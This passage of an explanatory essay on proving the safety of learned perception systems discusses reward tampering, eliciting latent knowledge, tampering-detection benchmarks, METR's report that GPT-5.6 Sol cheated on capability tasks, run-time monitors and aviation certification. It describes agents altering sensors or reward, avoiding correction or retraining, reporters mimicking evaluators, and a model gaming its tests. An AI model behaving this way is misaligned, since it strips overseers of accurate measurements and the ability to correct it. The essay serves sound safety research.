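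P > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is 67% if honest work earns 0.5 on average and 91% if it earns 0.9. An agent that does well at its task therefore needs more confidence before it uses the box, but it can gain that confidence by exploring.

The goal-seeking agent may use the box at a much lower P. If the real goal takes 10 steps and the box could produce the right observations in 4, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁴⁻¹⁰, or about 1.6%. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. But an engineer can't simply choose this agent, because it maximises learning and has no reason to keep an aircraft on the centreline.

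Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" and reserve the word "theorem" for more rigorous results. Hibbard agrees in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments are not complete proofs.

An agent that controls its reward doesn't necessarily become passive. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent receives the full reward for as long as its code runs, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code.

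### When changing the measurement pays

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent has an incentive of this kind. A diagram has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may affect the second. Influencing a variable can help the agent earn reward only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. For the controller that earns points for its estimated position, there are two such paths:

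action → aircraft's position → image → points

action → camera → image → points

The designers want the controller to use only the upper path. If they remove every arrow from the actions to the camera, the incentive to alter the camera disappears. But an arrow means only that an effect is possible, so a diagram can't prove that an incentive exists.

Some influence on a sensor is harmless, such as turning a camera to look elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes the relation between the relevant facts and the reading outside its intended range. Someone has to specify that range, as with an operating domain.

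Computing the points from a separate sensor can strengthen the incentive to alter sensor readings. A controller that steers by the image it is scored on loses useful information when it spoils that image. If the points came from a separate sensor, the controller could alter that sensor and still steer by the camera. The separate sensor helps only if the controller's actions can't affect it.

Another remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably performs the task, there is a reward function that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. But engineers who know such a policy could usually program it directly.

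Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the state instead of its readings. A controller that has altered its camera, but still represents the aircraft as 5 m off the line, then gains nothing from the altered image. Everitt and colleagues work out what this design requires:

- The scoring program must interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can earn points by entering belief states that the program misreads.
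- Some observations must reveal how the task is going. Otherwise a model trained to predict observations has no reason to represent progress.
- The agent must not gain by changing the model that produces its beliefs. This holds if the agent plans as though its present model will choose all its later actions, the scoring program stays fixed, and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

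An agent that anticipates changes to its model may instead gain by preventing them, including further training by its engineers.

The same distinction matters when an agent could alter its scoring program. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid world in which the program wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds until the agent meets a user who corrects the program. Suppose the agent judges every plan by its current program. If it anticipates the correction, its best plan is to avoid the user and collect rocks. If it ignores the possible correction, it doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. The result assumes that the reward depends only on the state of the world and that the program doesn't directly affect that state.

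These designs remove a reason to tamper, but the agent could still alter a sensor by accident, and its beliefs could still be false. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that his remedy needs an accurate model of the environment, though he argues that an agent without one will fail in simpler ways first.

### The guarded diamond

Interpreting a neural network's beliefs is hard because nobody chose what its internal numbers represent. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond, which people watch through a camera. A learned predictor uses recent images and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will record. The system searches many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

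A plan too complicated for people to follow might produce a video in which the diamond looks safe although it is gone. Extra cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than the system finds ways around them. They argue that a predictor that correctly forecasts such a video must in some sense know what happened to the diamond. They want to train a reporter, an additional part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

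People can label the right answers only for scenes they understand. At least two reporters fit those labels:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the diamond into an answer.
- A human simulator calculates what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

The direct translator and the human simulator both answer every correctly labelled scene correctly, so the labels can't be used to tell which one training has produced. They differ only when the video would mislead a person. Labelling mistakes can favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 scenes (invented numbers), the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990. Conformal prediction doesn't help either, because the scenes that people can label are not exchangeable with the ones they can't.

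Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal once they find a plausible case where it fails. They consider three ways to get better labels.

A person could operate the vault, try to mislead other people who are watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates the watchers would get some of these scenes wrong, while one that checks every explanation a person could think of would get them right, since a person devised the plans. The second reporter would still fail on a plan that depends on physics nobody understands.

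AI assistants could help people label harder scenes by teaching them more about the world. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. The remaining problem is the amount of computation this teaching requires. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce errors, and it may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than it takes to explain that knowledge to people. If computation is limited, the predictor could still contain knowledge that the best-informed person lacks, and a reporter that simulates this person would fail wherever that knowledge is needed.

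People could also use a program to find the model of the world that predicts best, and adopt that model. But it may have no variable for "diamond", in which case people could predict the video with it and still be unable to label where the diamond is.

Christiano and colleagues also examine changes to training meant to favour honest reporters, and argue that these are insufficient too. A later proposal, in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, uses pairs of worlds that look the same on camera, although the diamond is safe in only one. A human simulator gives the same answer for both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter that responds to some other difference between the worlds, or that always gives the wrong answer, would also earn this reward.

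The counterexamples show that each method can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues consider it an open question which reporter gradient descent would find.

### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of this argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model. An evaluation simulator instead gives the most probable answer according to the evaluator, which may be a person or a program.

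If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. The risk remains even if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong under some other conditions. In that case, true answers and answers the evaluator approves earn the same score throughout training, so a training method that doesn't distinguish between agents with optimal scores may produce an evaluation simulator.

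The theorem depends on that indifference. It doesn't rule out methods that inspect a network's internal calculations, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using them to provide feedback. The theorem also gives no probability that training will produce a simulator. The proofs assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so they don't cover a model that has no variable for "diamond".

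Honest reporting still wouldn't guarantee a small perception error, because an agent's best guess can be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers are always true only when the environment is suitable and the agent has enough information and ability. Otherwise, engineers would need a separate bound on how far the agent's best guess can be from the truth.

### Early tests of tampering detection

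*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets to test whether a network can help expose false measurements. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In a trusted part of the data, the measurements always match the truth. In the rest, they sometimes don't, and the detector has to separate cases where all the measurements are correctly positive from cases where they are all falsely positive. It can't use the true answers for training.

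The detectors build on networks trained to predict the measurements. The table gives the accuracy of those predictions as an AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector must determine | AUROC for predicting that all measurements are positive | Detection result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a diamond is still in a simulated vault | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
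| Whether an AI in a story will meet a profit target | 0.91 | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Whether a text meets a stated condition | 0.75 | The best method beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Whether a program is correct or only passes its tests | 0.80 | No new method clearly beat the baselines |

The ceiling is the performance of a detector trained on the true answers. For the vault, the four methods are close to this ceiling in the paper's summary table, but according to its main text, none of them came close.

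The best method for the stories and texts learns from examples whose measurements contradict each other, which suggests that something interfered with some of them. If a system always altered every measurement consistently, the method would have no such examples to learn from. The program test is the most realistic of the four, and the new methods did worst on it. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the networks' difficulty predicting both the test results and the programs' correctness.

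The researchers constructed the false cases themselves instead of training a system to tamper, and they used networks with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The results therefore don't show how well these methods would detect tampering by a much more capable system.

### A model that changed its own test score

A capability test is also a measurement, in which the model's ability is the state and its score is the reading. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model affected its own score. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

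METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts:

| Scoring of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
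| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. More test runs could narrow the confidence intervals, but they wouldn't show which scoring rule is right. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved the same tasks legitimately, while counting it as success credits the model with work it may not be able to do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. All three estimates count undetected cheating as success, so even the lowest, 11.3 hours, could be too high.

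METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change METR's conclusions.

METR found it reassuring that monitoring had exposed the cheating and other misconduct. Fewer detected cases in a later model would be harder to interpret, because the model might have stopped misbehaving or become better at avoiding detection. METR concludes that evaluators cannot distinguish these possibilities with the usual tests before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

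## Judge the whole argument

An assessor deciding whether to approve the taxiing aircraft receives several results, such as a proof about the controller, error measurements from recorded runs and a certificate for small image changes. Even if each is correct, the argument can fail because they don't fit together. The controller proof may need an error bound for a whole run while the measurements cover single images, or the team may have retrained the network after measuring its errors. The assessor first has to check that every result concerns the same network, operating domain and quantity.

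The labels need checking too, because the "true" positions are themselves measurements. If the survey equipment that supplied them can be wrong by 0.1 m, every error bound calculated from them grows by 0.1 m.

### What each guarantee depends on

| Guarantee | What it ranges over | Main assumption | How to check the assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception contract | Every sequence of estimates the contract permits | Estimates conform to the contract, and the motion model allows everything the vehicle can do | Labelled images, driving tests | An estimate outside the contract, new steering gains |
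| Observability test | Every pair of states in the model | The model includes every factor that affects the readings | Inspect the sensor and its mount, search for matching images from distant states | An unlisted factor, such as a camera that has slipped |
| Identifiability theorem | Every encoder that meets the training objective on unlimited data | The hidden variables follow the assumed distribution or dynamics | Compare codes with labelled images (a partial check) | Dependent variables, such as position and heading under steering |
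| Conformal bound | A chosen fraction of new cases | Exchangeability | Records of how the team collected the data, tests for drift | New conditions, treating images from one run as independent |
| Bound between dense samples | Every state close to a sample | A limit on how fast the error changes | Measured slopes can refute it but not confirm it | The edge of a shadow |
| Robustness certificate | Every image within a set distance of one image | The change stays within that distance, and the deployed program matches the verified one | Physical limits on the disturbance, a check of the arithmetic | Shadows, stickers, rounding |
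| Sensor-model proof | Every state and latent value in the model | The model can produce every camera image, or one close to it | Comparison with new camera images | Rain, repainted lines |
| Shift-robust bound | Every shift up to a chosen size | The real shift is no larger | Labelled images from the new conditions | A larger shift |
| Secure state estimation | Every forgery of up to q sensors | No more than q sensors, or groups of sensors, fail together | Trace shared causes of failure | One false signal that misleads several sensors |

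The checks in the fourth column are measurements and inspections, so the assessor has to judge how thorough they were.

A second guarantee doesn't make up for a weakness in the first if it has the same weakness. Suppose a team trains a sensor surrogate on images from 700 summer runs and calibrates a conformal bound on the same runs. The two results use different mathematics, but neither provides evidence about how well the system perceives in snow.

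### A probability budget for one run

Suppose the aircraft must stay within 3 m of the centreline, and reachability analysis proves that it will if the combined position and heading error stays below 1.2 m throughout the run. All the figures in this budget are invented. The engineers allow for these failures:

| What goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| The error exceeds 1.2 m at some point in the run | 0.01 |
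| The conditions have shifted since calibration | 0.02 |
| The calibration set was unlucky, so the 0.01 is too low | 0.001 |
| Total | at most 0.031 |

The total is valid even if the failures are related, because the union bound doesn't require independence. Assuming independence would lower the total only to 0.0308.

Each entry needs its own evidence. If every error in 688 independent calibration runs is below 1.2 m, that supports both the 0.01 and the 0.001, because 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just under 0.001. The 0.02 is a limit on the total-variation distance between the old and new runs, and calibration data can't establish that limit.

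An unlucky calibration set affects every later run, so a more informative claim is that, with 99.9% confidence, each run exceeds the error limit with probability at most 0.03. Over 1,000 runs, this allows an average of up to 30 runs that the proof doesn't cover. Most of them may still end safely. In the tests of Li and colleagues, the landings inside the operating domain ended safely despite violations of the contract.

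Mitra and colleagues describe a method that calculates how often such an error leads to an accident, which a sum of this kind can't show. Engineers make a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often the network gives each estimate in each true state. They combine the table with the controller and dynamics, and a program called a probabilistic model checker computes the chance that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. One version also gives confidence intervals, since the table comes from a limited number of images.

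But the method draws each estimate independently, using only the current state. If the network is wrong on 1% of images, the method assigns ten errors in a row a probability of 10⁻²⁰, even though a lasting shadow could cause them.

Some doubts don't correspond to any measured frequency. For example, the argument may also rely on a sensor surrogate that the assessor is 99% sure covers the real camera. If the proof supports no conclusion when the surrogate is wrong, the assessor has to add another 0.01 to the budget, however rigorous the proof is.

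### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation rules require failures that could destroy an aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence through testing alone takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years, and a change to the software would restart the count. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that engineers cannot measure such low software failure rates in a practical amount of time.

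If the aircraft makes one taxi run per flight hour, the budget's 0.031 is 31 million times the aviation limit. The two numbers describe different events, since an aircraft that exceeds its error bound seldom crashes. But the engineers would need other evidence to justify the whole factor of 31 million.

More calibration runs can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion. A conformal bound at that rate needs about a billion runs, and the allowance for distribution shift must be less than one in a billion. Nobody can show that the weather, for example, changes that little from one month to the next.

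Carmakers have the same difficulty with less demanding targets. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre* reports NVIDIA's view that no test fleet could in practice demonstrate a rate of one critical event in tens of millions of driving hours. Even 100 cars driving nonstop would need 34 years to demonstrate a rate of one in 10 million hours. NVIDIA's Halos SAFE framework therefore combines simulation, road tests and monitoring of cars in service. It is not a certification and doesn't guarantee that a vehicle is safe.

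### Let a simple monitor carry the safety claim

The network doesn't have to meet the aviation limit by itself if another part of the aircraft can prevent its errors from causing harm. In an architecture Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller runs the system, and a simple, verified program takes over before the system can become unsafe. This approach is called run-time assurance, and ASTM International, a standards body, has published a standard for aircraft that use it. In 2020, Darren Cofer and colleagues applied the approach to an aircraft that taxis by camera.

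Consider a monitor that measures the aircraft's position without the camera, to within 1 m, and can apply the brakes. The aircraft rolls at 5 m/s. With a delay of 1 second and braking at 2 m/s², it travels 5 + 6.25 = 11.25 m before it stops (the delay, braking and accuracy are invented). If its heading stays within 30 degrees of the runway direction, it moves at most 5.6 m sideways during this time. The runway's edge is 10 m from the centreline, so the monitor must brake when its reading reaches

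10 − 5.6 − 1 = 3.4 m.

The aircraft then stops on the runway whatever position the network outputs. The safety claim now depends on the monitor, the brakes and the heading limit, which the monitor must also enforce. The network's errors affect only how often the aircraft stops needlessly. It never stops needlessly if the network keeps it within 2.4 m of the centreline, because the monitor's reading then can't reach 3.4 m. A measurement accurate to 1 m may be too rough for smooth steering but good enough to decide when to brake.

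If the monitor can miss an error, the probability that both fail is

P(network fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the network fails).

Multiplying the budget's 0.031 by a miss rate of one in a thousand gives 0.000031 per run, still 31,000 times the aviation limit. Engineers can test the miss rate by feeding false estimates to the controller, and 3,000 trials without a miss would support a rate of one in a thousand at 95% confidence. These tests don't reproduce conditions that affect the network and the monitor together. If both use cameras, the same fog could blind them, so the miss rate in real failures could be far higher.

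Stopping must also be safe. An aircraft that brakes on a runway may be in the path of one about to land, and an aircraft in the air can't stop. A monitor for a landing system would have to command a climb early enough, or alert a pilot. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, warned in a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The pilot also needs training, timely alerts and a workable way to take over.

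### What aviation regulators ask for

Regulators give each item of ordinary aircraft software a design assurance level instead of requiring a measured failure rate. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software that doesn't affect safety. Higher levels require stricter checks. Developers trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests have exercised every part of it.

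These checks don't suit a neural network, because its weights don't correspond to requirements that anyone wrote. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, also points out that a single test input can exercise every neuron, so complete coverage proves almost nothing.

EASA has published guidance on what developers should provide instead, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list its main objectives. Developers must test the network on independent data that reflect the operating conditions and show that moving it to the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade its behaviour. They must also give "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse the network may do on new data than on its training data. The evidence can combine tests with theoretical analysis. This is the closest EASA comes to asking for a formal guarantee.

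EASA is still exploring formal verification as a way to meet its objectives. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, its joint project with the aerospace company Collins, used formal methods to help check the stability and robustness of a network that predicts how long mechanical bearings will last. Maintenance staff use the network's output on the ground, so the result establishes little about a camera on a runway.

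The guidance isn't yet binding law. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not responded to them by September. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal will apply the rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA's guidance has moved faster than the proposed rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present, and took comments on it until 12 August.

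An industry committee is also writing a standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first edition limited to networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change after deployment. That edition covers nothing above level C, the level for failures with major but not hazardous or catastrophic effects. The presentation gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Neither body appears to have published it yet.

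The US regulator, the FAA, objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network rather than on the finished network. It expects requirements and evidence for six properties: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. A robustness certificate would be direct evidence about sensitivity, and labelled samples can support claims about expected error and confidence, but the FAA doesn't require a proof for any of the six.

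The limit at level C makes monitors more important. ARP4754, the aviation standard for developing whole systems, allows one part to be at level A and an independent second part at level C, even if their joint failure would be catastrophic. A level A monitor beside a level C network would fit this pattern. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA doesn't currently lower the level of a learned component just because it belongs to a larger system. A developer would need EASA to agree to such an argument before relying on it.

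### Standards for cars

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to show a white lorry against a bright sky. Developers identify conditions that could cause such hazards, reduce the risk from them, and search for conditions they missed. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

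ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 and extends this work to machine learning. It calls for an organised argument that the learned component is safe enough, with evidence about the data, training, tests and the car's behaviour after sale. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. Developers can use formal proofs as evidence under either document, but neither makes a formal bound on perception error a general requirement.

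### Has anyone approved a learned perception system?

The clearest progress in aviation involves a small neural network that does no perception. Collins used it to replace a slow calculation that recommends cruising altitudes. The FAA agreed on the kind of evidence that would show compliance, which is a step short of certifying an aircraft that uses the network. The function is at level D, the lowest level with any effect on safety, and a pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

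The Swiss company Daedalean has developed a camera system that warns pilots of small private aircraft about other traffic. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected certification by early 2025. Daedalean's chief executive told Scerri at that year's Paris air show that the company had developed a certification method with both EASA and the FAA. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected approval first for systems that warn of runway overruns, and then for traffic detection. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first European approvals by the end of 2025. These were all forecasts or the company's own claims, and neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have announced approval of a learned perception system since.

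Road regulators have approved whole driving functions that include perception. In December 2021, Germany's motor transport authority used an international regulation to approve Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which could drive in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The authority based its approval on tests of the car's behaviour and an audit of its safety case, not on a proven bound on perception error. In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no federal agency approves a perception system before customers use it.

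### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Some researchers want safety arguments to rely on proofs much more than certification now requires. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, sets out a general plan with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. If certainty is out of reach, the proof may instead establish a limit on the probability of harm.

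The taxiing studies follow this plan on a small scale. Their world model consists of the sensor surrogate and the equations of motion, and their specification requires the aircraft to stay on the runway.

Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the plan won't produce strong guarantees about the physical world. He argues that a proof concerns symbols and applies to a machine only as far as the symbols describe it. Most of the threats that worry the plan's supporters involve people, biology or other systems too complex to model in enough detail. Even a perfect model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which nobody can collect for such systems. He adds that a proof certificate can't replace physical inspection, because a machine can wear out or someone can tamper with it after the proof is finished.

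Supporters agree that the proofs are relative to a model. They answer that engineers already trust models of bridges and aircraft, and that a model only has to include everything that could happen, so it can leave uncertain quantities as ranges. If observations contradict the model while the system is running, a monitor can switch to a simpler, safer controller. Supporters can also start with narrow applications whose physics is well understood.

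The case for loose models is strong for motion, where a controller may be provably safe even if the model permits any skid up to a certain size. It is weaker for cameras, because a sensor model that permits any image from any position includes the real camera, but by the half-distance limit no network can then estimate the position usefully. A useful sensor model has to include every real image and exclude most others.

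Geometry comes close to this for a flat sign of known shape, but for the taxiing aircraft, the gap between generated and simulated images may be too large for the steering to tolerate. Dickson's objection therefore fits the present evidence for cameras outdoors. The gap may not stay this large, since the surrogates that Akinwande and colleagues trained matched their images more closely than earlier surrogates did. Engineers can also avoid modeling the camera by basing the proof on a monitor with a simpler sensor, as in the braking example.

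Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple, to develop the plan. The programme aimed to build tools for writing world models and specifications, use AI to help produce models and proofs, and test the approach in areas such as energy and telecommunications. So far it appears to have published mainly mathematical theory and early software for building models. None of this work seems to include a proven error bound for a learned perception system with a real camera, so the programme hasn't yet answered Dickson's objection for systems like the taxiing aircraft.
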